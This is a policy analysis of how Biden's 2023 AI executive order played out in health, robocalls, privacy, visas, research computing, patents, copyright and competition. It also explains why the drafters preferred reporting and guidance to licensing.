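The order's strategy for AI in drug development was supposed to set principles for every phase and identify where the government needed new rules, money or legal powers. The closest public document to that strategy is the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI that companies use to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality.

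Under the draft, a company first defines the question the model will help answer. It then judges the risk by how much the decision depends on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. Suppose a company wants a model to choose which trial volunteers can go home after a dose that sometimes causes a dangerous reaction. The company needs strong evidence that the model works if the model alone decides, but weaker evidence may be enough if every volunteer stays under observation anyway. The draft doesn't cover the use of AI to discover drugs, so it is narrower than the strategy Biden wanted.

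HHS released a new AI strategy on 4 December 2025. The American Hospital Association reported that the strategy covers internal operations, research and public health, and supports Trump's AI policies. Health Law Advisor reported that HHS also issued a plan to comply with M-25-21, OMB's current memorandum on government AI.

The administration has also moved to limit regulation of AI used outside the government. In April 2025, it left proposed AI safeguards out of a final rule on private Medicare plans. Insurers can still use an algorithm to help decide what to cover, but they must consider each patient's circumstances. In December 2025, HHS proposed dropping HTI-1's model-card requirement, which would remove the most useful federal source of information for hospitals choosing AI that the FDA doesn't review.

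### Transport and schools

The Transportation Department's tasks consisted mostly of gathering advice, and none set a vehicle safety standard. Its internal council had to support pilot projects and work out when officials would know enough to regulate. Three advisory committees had to consider safe uses of AI, and the department's research agency had to consult the public on AI's opportunities and risks, including for self-driving vehicles. The agency asked for comments in May 2024.

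The order gave the Education Department a year to produce guidance and an "AI toolkit" for school leaders, covering human review of AI decisions, privacy law and safeguards specific to education. The department published the toolkit in October 2024. Districts did not have to use it, but it could help them decide, for example, what to ask a company selling software that predicts which students will drop out. In March 2025, the department closed the office that wrote the toolkit.

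### Did the order lead to the robocall ruling?

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a copy of Biden's voice told them to skip the state's primary. On 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) released a unanimous ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Section 8(e) of the order had encouraged the commission to combat AI robocalls, so the ruling appears to have resulted from the order.

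FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) contains little evidence that the order prompted the ruling. It relies on the 1991 law and cites the order only in a footnote about AI's challenges. One commissioner, Geoffrey Starks, praised the order in a separate statement, but he also described the ruling as a response to 26 state attorneys general. The commission had opened its inquiry into AI calls on 16 November 2023, 17 days after Biden signed the order. It normally publishes a draft three weeks before a vote, so its staff had probably written the inquiry before the signing. The order may have encouraged the commission somewhat, but the ruling would almost certainly have come without it.

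A company can still use an AI voice in a robocall if the person it calls has agreed beforehand, and there are exceptions for emergencies and some other calls. FCC (2024) was therefore too broad in announcing that it had made AI voices in robocalls "illegal". The message must identify the caller, and a sales call must offer a way to opt out of future ones.

The ruling didn't depend on the order, so the revocation left it in place. A June 2025 Supreme Court decision affects the ruling more than the revocation did, because federal trial courts no longer have to follow the commission's reading of the 1991 law. They may well agree with it anyway, since a federal appeals court had already described an artificial voice in similar terms in 2023.

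### The personal data that agencies buy

Section 9 begins with data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. Some agencies have bought location data from brokers without a warrant. AI makes such purchases more revealing because it can combine scattered records to infer someone's religion, health or habits.

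The order required OMB to identify the personal data that agencies bought and to review their rules for handling it. OMB also had 180 days to ask the public how to improve privacy impact assessments. A 2002 law requires agencies to write these assessments before they buy or build a system that collects identifiable information, explaining what they will collect, why, and how they will protect it.

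OMB requested comments on the assessments in January 2024 and on purchased data that October. It apparently never issued new guidance on either. The order didn't prohibit any purchases, and it exempted data used for national security, where secrecy makes abuse hardest to discover. In April 2024, the House passed a bill to stop police and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate didn't pass it.

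### Differential privacy

Section 9 also promoted privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people use data while revealing less about individuals. The National Science Foundation had to fund a research network on them, and NIST had a year to write guidelines on one method, differential privacy.

Suppose a county publishes the number of residents with HIV every week. If the figure rises from 40 to 41 in a week when one man moves in and nothing else changes, his neighbors can work out that he has HIV. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the published figure. A parameter called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. Any given result can be at most e^ε times as likely with one person's record in the data as without it, where e is about 2.718.

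With ε = 0.5, a standard method adds noise with an average size of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so the county might publish 39 or 43. Each possible figure is at most e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely if the man has HIV as if he doesn't. A neighbor who was 50% sure he had HIV could become at most 1.65 ÷ 2.65 ≈ 62% sure after seeing the figure.

This guarantee is easy to misunderstand, which is why NIST's guidelines, SP 800-226, tell agencies to look beyond ε itself. Three of the hazards show up in the county's figures:

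- Repeated releases weaken the protection. Ten weekly figures, each with fresh noise at ε = 0.5, give a total of 5, and the neighbor could become 99% sure.
- The protection may cover a single record instead of a person. If the county counts clinic visits and the man made eight, noise meant to hide one visit gives him an ε of 4, and the neighbor could become 98% sure.
- Noise hurts small groups most. An average error of 2 hardly matters in a count of 4,000, but it is half of a count of 4.

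The guidelines also warn about software errors that break the mathematical guarantee, and about who can see the original data before noise is added. When training an AI model, developers can limit how much each record influences the adjustments to the model and add noise to those adjustments. This makes the model less likely to repeat someone's details, but usually somewhat less accurate.

NIST released a draft in December 2023 and the final version in March 2025, more than four months late and after Trump had revoked the order. The final version remains useful to anyone checking a vendor's privacy claims.

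### The law that only Congress could pass

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The main health privacy law, HIPAA, covers most doctors, hospitals and insurers, along with companies that handle records for them. It usually doesn't cover fitness apps or chatbots that people use at home. Biden couldn't fill this gap by executive order, because no statute lets a president set privacy rules for every company.

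The White House's announcement of the order asked Congress to pass a bipartisan data privacy law, with particular attention to children. The American Hospital Association (2023) attributed this request to the order itself, but the order's sections on consumers and privacy don't include it. In 2024, senior members of both parties proposed the American Privacy Rights Act, which would have limited the data companies could collect and let people see and delete their data. Objections from House leaders helped stop the bill that June, when a committee canceled its vote.

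Regulators have not added the missing privacy protections either. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in December 2024 to bring more data brokers under the law on credit reports, then withdrew the plan in May 2025. Congress has apparently not passed a general privacy law, although about 20 states have their own. A company's privacy policy and the user's home state therefore largely determine what the company may do with symptoms the user types into a chatbot.

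## How did the order promote research, competition, creators' rights and skilled immigration?

Section 5 called for easier visas for AI specialists, shared computing power for researchers, guidance on patents and copyright, and more competition in the AI market. The research computing program continued after the order ended and is becoming permanent. Some visa changes also lasted, though Trump has since made skilled immigration harder in other ways. The promised advice on copyright apparently never appeared.

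### What a president can change about visas

Congress decides which visas exist and how many people can get the scarcest ones. Most private employers share 85,000 new H-1B places a year. There are about 140,000 green cards (permanent residence) a year for workers and their families, and people born in any one country can normally get no more than 7% of them. Biden couldn't change these numbers, but officials decide how to interpret the criteria, how quickly to process applications and which jobs or countries go on certain lists. Section 5.1 concentrated on those decisions.

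| Visa | Who can use it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| O-1A | Temporary workers with extraordinary ability in science, education, business or athletics | Demanding evidence, but no yearly cap |
| H-1B | Temporary workers in jobs that need a degree | A lottery, for most private employers |
| J-1 | Exchange visitors, including researchers | Some must go home for two years before they can switch to certain other visas |
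| EB-1 | Green cards for people with extraordinary ability (EB-1A), outstanding professors and some executives | Demanding evidence |
| EB-2 | Green cards for people with advanced degrees or exceptional ability | The employer usually has to show that no qualified American is available |

An EB-2 applicant can skip the job offer and the search for American workers by getting a national interest waiver, which requires showing that the work matters to the country.

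### What the agencies did

The Department of Homeland Security had proposed its H-1B rule a week before Biden signed the order, and the order only told the department to continue. In February 2024, the department finished one part, which changed the lottery to select people instead of registrations, so a worker with five would-be employers no longer had five chances. Eligible registrations fell from about 759,000 to 470,000 in the next lottery. The rest of the rule made it easier for founders to get an H-1B through their own companies and for some research nonprofits to avoid the cap. It took effect on 17 January 2025 and stayed in force after Trump revoked the order three days later.

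In December 2024, the State Department updated the J-1 skills list, which names the countries and fields that trigger the two-year return rule. It removed more than 30 countries, including China and India. A Chinese machine-learning researcher who was subject to the rule only because of the list could now apply to stay, even if she had arrived years earlier. The rule still applied to foreign doctors in training and visitors with government funding.

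An H-1B worker can be in the United States legally after the visa stamp in their passport has expired, but if they travel abroad, they need a new stamp from a consulate before they can return. In the renewal pilot, which ran from January to April 2024, the State Department let up to 20,000 workers renew by mail from inside the country. Workers qualified only if an American consulate in Canada or India had issued their earlier visa. No permanent program appears to have followed.

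Schedule A is a list of occupations, mainly nursing and physical therapy, in which the Labor Department already accepts that American workers are scarce, so employers can skip the usual search for them. In December 2023, a week after the order's deadline, the department asked whether to add AI and other technical jobs, but it never changed the list.

U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides these petitions, clarified the criteria for the most skilled applicants. In October 2024 it confirmed that an award won as part of a team can count toward an EB-1A. In January 2025 it gave examples of evidence that people in critical and emerging technologies can submit for an O-1A, and confirmed that a company the applicant owns can file the petition. It was less generous with national interest waivers that month, telling officers to check that an applicant's degree relates to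 the proposed work.

### What the approval figures show

The approval rate for national interest waivers fell while the order was in force. National Law Review puts it at about 80% in fiscal year 2023 (which ended a month before the signing), 71% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. The EB-1A approval rate also fell, after staying between 70% and 75% for several years.

| Decisions made in | O-1 | EB-1A | EB-2 waiver |
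|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 94.6% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| April to June 2025 | 93.8% | 66.6% | 54.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 92.7% | 53.4% | 35.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 91.0% | 47.5% | 42.6% |

The figures for the first half of 2025 come from Manifest Law, an immigration law firm. Most of the later figures are in two of its news reports, *USCIS Releases Q4 Approval Data for Fiscal Year 2025* (Espinoza Jaen) and *USCIS Releases First Quarter Approval Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (Espinoza Jaen, 2026).

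These numbers can't show whether the order helped AI specialists, because they cover every field, and the O-1 figures also include artists. The only AI-specific evidence is anecdotal. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) said it had seen favorable decisions on AI-related O-1, EB-1 and waiver petitions under Biden.

The pool of applicants also changed. VisaNation Law Group's *FY 2026 Approval Rates Show Increased Scutiny for EB-1A and EB-2 NIW* reports that waiver petitions rose from 21,973 in fiscal year 2022 to 66,276 in fiscal year 2025. If USCIS had decided every petition in the year it arrived, a 96% approval rate in 2022 would have meant about 21,100 approvals, and a 55% rate in 2025 about 36,600. So approvals can rise even as the approval rate falls, and the larger pool may include more weak applicants.

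That explains the slow decline before 2025 better than the steeper drop afterwards. The EB-1A rate fell 25 percentage points in nine months, which is very fast for a change in who applies. Stricter officers are a more likely cause, though USCIS was also working through a large backlog.

### Measures that moved the other way

In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country, initially for a year. A large AI company can afford this for a star researcher, but a start-up or university often can't. The Department of Homeland Security then changed the lottery again for 2026, giving people in the highest of four wage bands four entries and those in the lowest band one. This may help highly paid senior AI engineers at the expense of new graduates.

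The administration also announced travel restrictions on several countries on 4 June 2025, according to Chambers' *Corporate Immigration 2025* (2025). Brookings' *How the Trump administration is eroding the immigrant talent pipeline* projected that Chinese and Indian students would get about a third of student visas in 2025, down from almost 43% in 2024. Many future AI researchers enter the country on student visas, so a lasting fall would probably outweigh anything section 5.1 achieved.

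### Shared computing for researchers

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data, models and training they couldn't otherwise get. The order gave the National Science Foundation (NSF) 90 days to launch a pilot, and NSF met that deadline in January 2024. Agencies and companies supply the resources. The private partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GovExec (2026). NSF also lists contributions of expertise, such as the Defense Department's help in managing and allocating computing time.

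NSF announced that one company, Voltage Park, had pledged a million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $2 million at $2 an hour. If a single project used all the hours at 40% of the chips' maximum 8-bit speed, it could do roughly 2.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 3% of the order's reporting threshold. That is plenty to study how models work or adapt an existing one to read medical scans, but far too little for a university to train a rival to a leading commercial model.

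NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* counts more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, from every state. By September 2026, NSF reported over 800 projects and more than 25 private partners. These figures don't show how much of the research would have happened without NAIRR, though NSF says many of the teams would have found it difficult or impossible.

The NAIRR pilot was due to end in January 2026. MeriTalk reports that NSF is instead making the program permanent, and that on 1 September 2026 it announced an operations center to run the national portal, coordinate suppliers and support users. Congress never provided anything close to the $2.6 billion that the program's planners wanted, so NAIRR relies heavily on donations from the companies whose dominance of AI research it was supposed to offset.

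The order's other research targets are harder to trace. NSF appears to have missed its April 2025 deadline for four new AI institutes. It announced two astronomy institutes in September 2024 and another round of new and renewed institutes only in July 2025. The Energy Department had to start a pilot to help train 500 new researchers by 2025, but there seems to be no public count of how many it trained. NSF also had a deadline to fund a regional research hub that prioritized AI, and met it by funding a center for regenerative medicine in North Carolina.

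### Can someone patent what an AI system designed?

American courts have held that only a human can be an inventor. In the leading case, Stephen Thaler tried to name his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor on two patent applications, and a federal appeals court ruled against him in 2022. The court did not decide whether a person can patent something invented with an AI system's help. The order gave the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) 120 days to issue guidance on this question to its examiners and to applicants.

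USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) came out on 13 February 2024, two weeks early. It borrowed a test that courts use to decide whether several people are joint inventors. Each person must contribute significantly to the idea, make a contribution that is not trivial compared with the whole invention, and do more than explain what is already well known. USPTO applied this even to someone working alone with AI, and to every claim in the patent separately. (A claim is a numbered sentence that defines something the patent protects.)

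WilmerHale's *USPTO Issues Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) describes a USPTO example about a transaxle, a part that combines gears and axle, for a remote-controlled car. Under the guidance, an engineer who asks an AI system for a transaxle and seeks a patent on its first answer is probably not an inventor. Building the part or owning the AI system doesn't change that. She could qualify if she significantly changed the design, or if she wrote her prompt to draw out a particular solution to a specific problem. No one could patent the design unless a person contributed significantly to it.

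The USPTO under Trump withdrew all of this on 28 November 2025. Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025) links the change to Trump's order to review Biden's AI policies. USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database, and applies the joint-inventor test only when two or more people are involved. Someone who works alone with AI must meet the ordinary standard of "conception", a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

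Read literally, this could be stricter than the 2024 test. Suppose the engineer designs the gears, the AI system designs the casing, and one claim covers both. In 2024, her significant contribution would probably have been enough. On the literal reading, she must now have conceived both parts, and it is unclear whether reading and understanding the casing design counts as conceiving it.

In practice, the new guidance is probably more lenient. Rich and Borella (2025), two patent lawyers, point out that both versions rest on the same court decisions but differ in emphasis. Examiners generally presume that the named inventors are correct, and the new leadership wants them to be more willing to grant patents. But neither version binds the courts, so a competitor can still argue years later that the engineer only had a goal and the AI system found the solution. Rich and Borella therefore advise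 inventors to sketch their ideas before using AI and to keep their prompts.

The order also gave USPTO 270 days to issue further guidance on which AI inventions are eligible for patents, and USPTO did so in July 2024. In one of the guidance's examples, using a neural network only to detect unusual network traffic is too abstract to patent, but a method that also identifies malicious data and blocks it can qualify.

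### Why the copyright advice had to wait

Biden couldn't direct the U.S. Copyright Office as he could USPTO, because the office is part of the Library of Congress. It had also begun its own study of AI two months before the order. The order therefore required USPTO's director to consult the office and then recommend possible executive actions to the President. The recommendations were due 270 days after the signing or 180 days after the office published its study, whichever came later. They had to cover protection for works made with AI and the use of copyrighted works in training.

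The Copyright Office split its study into parts. USPTO announced that the first, published on 31 July 2024, had started the first 180-day period, which ended on 27 January 2025, a week after Trump revoked the order. The first part covered digital replicas, meaning realistic copies of a person's voice or appearance, and recommended a federal law against knowingly distributing them without permission, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 1 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2024). It did not cover either of the two subjects the drafters had named. The parts on AI outputs and on training followed on 29 January and 9 May 2025, when USPTO was no longer required to give advice, and there is no public sign that it ever did.

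### What the study concluded

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) says existing law can settle who owns AI outputs. Copyright protects what a human author expresses, even if the author used AI as an aid. Purely AI-made material gets no protection, and with current tools, prompts alone don't give a person enough control over the result to qualify. An illustrator who uploads her own drawing and asks a generator to color it keeps her rights in whatever remains visible of the drawing, but if she only types a description, however long, she probably has no copyright in the picture.

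Training is more contentious, because developers copy enormous numbers of works without permission. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) finds that several stages of training would infringe copyright unless they count as fair use. Courts decide that case by case, weighing the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market.

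The Copyright Office thought that training a model for research or analysis is unlikely to produce substitutes for the originals. In its view, using "vast troves" of works commercially to produce competing content goes beyond fair use, especially if the developer got the works illegally. It also accepted a newer theory called market dilution. For example, if AI tools flood bookshops with cheap thrillers, human thriller writers may lose sales even if none of those books copies theirs. Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report* (2026) notes that the Copyright Act doesn't mention this theory and that no controlling court decision has clearly adopted it.

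The office advised the government to let companies and creators negotiate licenses for now. It opposed a compulsory license, under which the law would fix the price and owners couldn't refuse, because such systems are hard to undo. Where voluntary deals fail, it preferred to let one organization license a whole category of works, with owners free to opt out. This sequence is sensible, but the office acknowledges that some developers may see little reason to pay while courts might still let them train for free.

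Trump fired the Librarian of Congress the day before the training report came out and Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, the day after, according to Skadden's *Copyright Office Weighs In on AI Training and Fair Use* (2025). Perlmutter sued, and on 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court let her stay in office while the case continues. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Artificial Intelligence Study* page still lists the report as a "pre-publication" version. A final version could influence judges but wouldn't bind them. In 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training on copyrighted books was fair use in the cases before them, though one of them ruled that fair use didn't cover the developer's library of pirated copies.

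### Chips, cloud and data in a few hands

A few companies control most of the chips, data centers and data that developers need to train a leading model. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent computing to AI developers, invest in them, and build competing models. When computing is scarce, they could favor their partners or their own products. Section 5.3 therefore directed agencies to use their existing powers to promote competition. It encouraged but did not require the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to do the same, including by writing rules.

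In January 2024, the FTC ordered five companies to provide information about three partnerships. A year later it published a staff study, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). According to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

The staff found that developers had to spend much of this money on their investor's cloud services. In a hypothetical deal, a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer that agrees to spend $3 billion on its servers. The cloud company gets most of its cash back as sales and still owns a stake in the developer. The developer gets discounted computing but may find it expensive to change suppliers. Its investor can also see confidential information about its models and finances, which could help the investor build a rival product.

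The study didn't conclude that any of this was illegal, and it didn't measure the effect on competition. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, voted to publish it because he thought the public deserved to know how the deals worked. But in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he objected to the pages on possible harms as speculation from a quick study of three deals. That description is fair, though the contract terms are valuable evidence. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days after the statement. He had warned against rushing to regulate AI, but also against letting large technology companies control the firms that might challenge them.

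The FTC wrote no competition rule for AI. In September 2024, it announced five consumer protection cases over deceptive uses of AI, including one against Rytr, whose software could write fake product reviews. Ferguson dissented in that case, and under his leadership the FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

Section 5.3 also tried to help smaller firms directly. The Commerce Department had to open its new semiconductor research center to start-ups, but in 2025 the department took back the $7.4 billion it had set aside for the nonprofit running the center. The Small Business Administration had to prioritize up to $2 million in prize money for programs that help start-ups use AI, while Microsoft's reported investment in OpenAI was almost 7,000 times that amount.

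### Useful, or too small to matter?

Supporters of section 5 could argue that it dealt with real shortages of people and computing power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Unlocking American Competitiveness*, for example, presents the visa provisions as part of a global competition for talent. The J-1 change and the research resource support this argument because both helped identifiable people and outlasted the order.

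Critics saw the order mainly as a burden on innovation. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, warned on the day of the signing that it would keep new competitors out of the market. The complaint that section 5 was too small to make up for this is half right. Its sums were tiny for the AI industry, but so were the order's demands on small developers, who generally fell far below the reporting threshold. (Whether the order as a whole balanced safety and innovation well is a larger question.)

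Section 5 was small mostly because Biden lacked the power or money to do more. Congress would have to fund research computing on the scale planners wanted, and only Congress can raise visa limits. It last enlarged the H-1B program in 2004.

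## Why did the drafters choose reporting and guidance over licensing, and did it work?

Biden could not have required licenses for AI models without Congress, and his advisers didn't want to require them yet. They wanted to know what companies were building before anyone wrote rules for it. Agencies finished nearly all the tasks the order gave them on time, but no federal law on advanced AI followed. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that also ruled out licensing, and ten days later his administration forced a leading model off the market.

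### Seven months of drafting

Participants trace the order to the spring of 2023. *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024) reports that Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, took a laptop into the Oval Office that March. In her own account, given in the magazine profile *Arati Prabhakar*, she and Biden asked ChatGPT about an obscure legal case he knew, then had it explain the case for a first grader and turn it into a legal brief and a song. Biden quickly moved on to how people would use the tool.

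Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, led the drafting. *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a profile based partly on two interviews with him, describes a centrist Democrat who had come to distrust large technology companies. Reed had helped write California's 2018 privacy law and seen a federal privacy bill fail in 2022. According to the profile, that failure convinced people that Congress could not keep up with the internet, and moved technology policy toward the White House.

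Reed chaired a White House meeting on AI up to three times a week. National security officials worried about China and Russia using AI for military purposes, and about terrorists gaining the same capabilities. Economic officials feared that rules would stifle American companies. A reporting requirement gave security officials information without blocking the companies' work, which may be part of why the drafters chose it.

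Biden also asked Barack Obama to consult with the White House team, and Obama kept in touch with Reed and other senior aides through the summer and fall, aides to Biden and Obama told NBC News. Fortune (2023) reported that Biden's last review of the text was scheduled for 30 minutes and took 70.

### What companies had already promised

In May 2023, the White House called in the chief executives of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic and gave them a month to come back with ideas for rules. On 21 July it announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, and eight more joined in September. The main commitments covered only future models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other best models then available.

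Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told the Washington AI Network podcast (2024) that the order "built on" these commitments. The order made some of them partly compulsory.

| Companies' promise in July 2023 | What the order did with it |
|---|---|
| Test models before release, including with outside experts | Required reports on tests, but no tests |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Required reports on the protection |
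| Publish each major model's abilities and limits | Required confidential reports to the Commerce Department |
| Develop ways to mark AI-made images and audio | Called for guidance, and for labels on the government's own content |

Buchanan said the order used the Defense Production Act to make sure companies were "actually doing the safety tests". He overstated the requirement, because the order's interim rules covered only tests a company had chosen to run. A company that skipped a test would have broken its July promise but not the order. Buchanan also said companies had to turn over the results before release, but neither the order nor the proposed rule guaranteed that.

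Critics called the July commitments toothless, and officials replied that they were what was possible in a month. Wang and colleagues (2025) later scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their promises. The average score was about 53% overall and 17% for protecting model weights. Low scores may partly reflect secrecy, since a company with good security has reasons not to describe it. But as is usually the case with voluntary promises, the public could not tell whether a company had broken its promise or just not disclosed its work.

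### Did outside groups write the order?

In December 2023, Politico reported that staff at RAND, a research organization, had helped draft the order, including its reporting requirements for large models. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Critics argued that a wealthy donor was steering policy toward distant dangers and away from present harms such as discrimination. RAND replied that it had provided expertise at officials' request, and denied that donors determined its advice.

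RAND's involvement is well established, but its effect is harder to judge. Reporting was already under discussion, and the companies had promised in July to share information with the government. The order also covered discrimination, workers and privacy at length. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden’s New AI Order* (2023), suggested another reason for the order's length, that it was an attempt to "paper over" tension between rival factions, some of them inside the Democratic Party.

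### License, liability or no new rules

The best-known call for licensing came from OpenAI, which would have needed a license itself. On 16 May 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license AI models above a certain level of capability, with the power to take a license away if a developer broke its safety standards. At the same hearing, an IBM executive argued for regulating particular uses of AI instead.

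In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework that called for an independent body to license developers of advanced general-purpose models and of models for high-risk uses such as face recognition. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) had laid out the idea in more detail that July. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to keep regulators informed, and ways to enforce the standards, possibly including licenses. Biden's order covers roughly the first two, but its standards are voluntary.

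Opponents thought licensing would favor the largest companies. OpenAI could pay lawyers and wait months for approval, while a start-up or a group of volunteers publishing an open model might not be able to. An agency could also be slow, or come to depend on the expertise of the companies it regulated. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged these dangers. Altman changed his position, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

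Liability was the main alternative for people who wanted to hold companies responsible for harm without requiring permission to release. A company could release what it liked but would have to pay for the harm it caused. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework also included liability, with a right for victims to sue.

Liability works badly for very large disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion releases a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected harm to society is $200 million, but the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million. A safeguard that costs $50 million and removes the risk would be a bargain for society and a waste of money for the developer. (Insurance requirements could narrow the gap, if anyone would sell the insurance.)

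The remaining option was to rely on existing law. Fraud and discrimination were already illegal, whatever tools people used, and Buchanan himself said AI was not a "get-out-of-jail-free card". But existing law did little to address a dangerous model that had not yet hurt anybody.

### A president without the power, and advisers without the wish

Licensing faced a legal obstacle because the order's main authority over developers let officials demand information but not forbid a release. Writing about Trump's 2026 order, Just Security argues that a president can't impose a permit system for AI models unless an existing statute supports it or Congress passes a new one, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The same reasoning applied in 2023. Licensing might also raise free speech problems if courts treated a model's code or outputs as protected speech. Congress would then have to include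 clear criteria, prompt deadlines and a right to go to court in any licensing law.

Buchanan accepted this limit, saying that what the government can compel is "ultimately a congressional question". But he also told the podcast that he didn't want to be "unduly limiting the potential of AI". That preference would have remained even if Congress had offered Biden the power.

He explained the preference more fully in a December 2024 talk, transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). The government understood nuclear technology, space flight and the early internet because it had paid for them. Private companies had paid for modern AI, so the government knew less about it and had little control over what they produced. On this view, officials had to learn about the technology before they could regulate it well.

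Buchanan also argued that safety helps a technology advance, and called the administration's approach a "light touch". He gave the example of railroads, which ran faster after companies and the government agreed on safety standards. In 1893, though, Congress required railroads to use air brakes and automatic couplers, and aviation, his other example, depends on licensed pilots and certified aircraft. Both cases suggest that safety can speed up an industry, but they are poor evidence for leaving safety voluntary.

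The preference for information probably mattered a good deal by itself, apart from the lack of power to require licenses. If lack of power had been the only obstacle, Biden would probably have asked Congress for a licensing law. When he signed the order, he said that Congress still needed to act, but he apparently never sent it such a bill. A licensing bill would have had poor prospects in a divided Congress anyway. But state lawmakers, who had the power to write binding rules, also mostly chose disclosure.

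### Objections from three directions

Industry groups and supporters of open models feared that a requirement to report would become a requirement to get permission. Officials who have a company's test results can ask awkward questions about them, and a company that depends on government goodwill may treat those questions as orders. Reporting rules also have to define a dangerous model, and a later Congress could reuse that definition in a licensing law.

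Buchanan said the order "doesn't limit what they can develop". In *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, a 2025 interview with him, the journalist Ezra Klein summarized Buchanan's repeated defense as being that everything was voluntary and the administration had asked only for safety data. That is close to accurate as a description of how companies fared under Biden. BIS sent one survey, and there is no public sign that it used the answers to delay a model.

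Safety advocates had the opposite complaint, that nothing in the order could stop a release. If a developer had reported in 2024 that its new model could walk a novice through making a biological weapon, BIS could only have asked more questions, and officials could only have urged the company to wait. The drafters could only reply that Congress would have to supply the power. Four days after the signing, CNAS's *Biden Took the First Step With AI Commitments* (2023) likewise called on Congress to take up the framework.

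Civil society groups wanted rights that people could enforce in court, and the drafters pointed to existing anti-discrimination and consumer law. When asked whether companies would have to tell the public more about their training data, Buchanan said the government had no legal authority to make them.

### Who counted the finished work?

Researchers at Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, counted about 150 requirements in a line-by-line review of the order. The Congressional Research Service counted "more than 100" actions. Both counts are valid because the total depends on whether a sentence with two instructions counts once or twice.

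The White House published progress reports at 90, 180 and 270 days and at one year. Each relied on the agencies' own accounts and stated that they had completed every action due. The one-year report counted more than 100 actions, all on schedule, and Buchanan repeated in December 2024 that agencies had met "100 percent" of the deadlines.

That is slightly overstated. The Labor Department was a week late in asking whether to add AI jobs to its list of shortage occupations. The national security memorandum is less clear-cut. Buchanan told the podcast in June 2024 that "we can't miss on July 26th", but Biden didn't sign the memorandum until 24 October. The deadline applied only to sending him a proposed version, so the White House could count the task as done on time.

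Still, the record is unusually good. When Biden signed the order, Stanford law professor Daniel Ho pointed out that the federal government had struggled to carry out earlier AI orders, according to Stanford Law School's *The politics of Biden’s vast new AI order*. In 2022, Ho and two colleagues could verify the implementation of fewer than 40% of the requirements in two earlier AI orders and a related statute. Close attention from the White House probably explains much of the difference. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan credited Reed and Biden with backing his team "at every turn".

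He also said that the government hired "probably more than a thousand people" in 2023 and 2024 to build its capacity in AI policy. The White House counted just over 250 AI staff by October 2024. He may have included a wider range of jobs, but the published figure is safer to use.

The Government Accountability Office made the best independent checks. In September 2024 it reported that agencies had fully carried out all 13 of the requirements it checked, which covered managing AI and hiring staff and had fallen due by March. Its later review of the critical infrastructure assessments looked at their quality and found none complete, although that task would count as done on a checklist.

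Completion of the order's tasks is also weak evidence that anyone behaved differently. The clearest changes were inside the government, where agencies appointed AI officers and disclosed hundreds more uses of AI. There is little evidence that the order changed behavior elsewhere. Developers published more about their testing during these years, but they had promised to do that before the order, and customers and journalists wanted it too. Nobody seems to have measured how many employers followed the Labor Department's advice or how many developers changed a test because of NIST.

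### The states choose disclosure

California came close to a stricter approach in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure and took effect on 1 January 2026.

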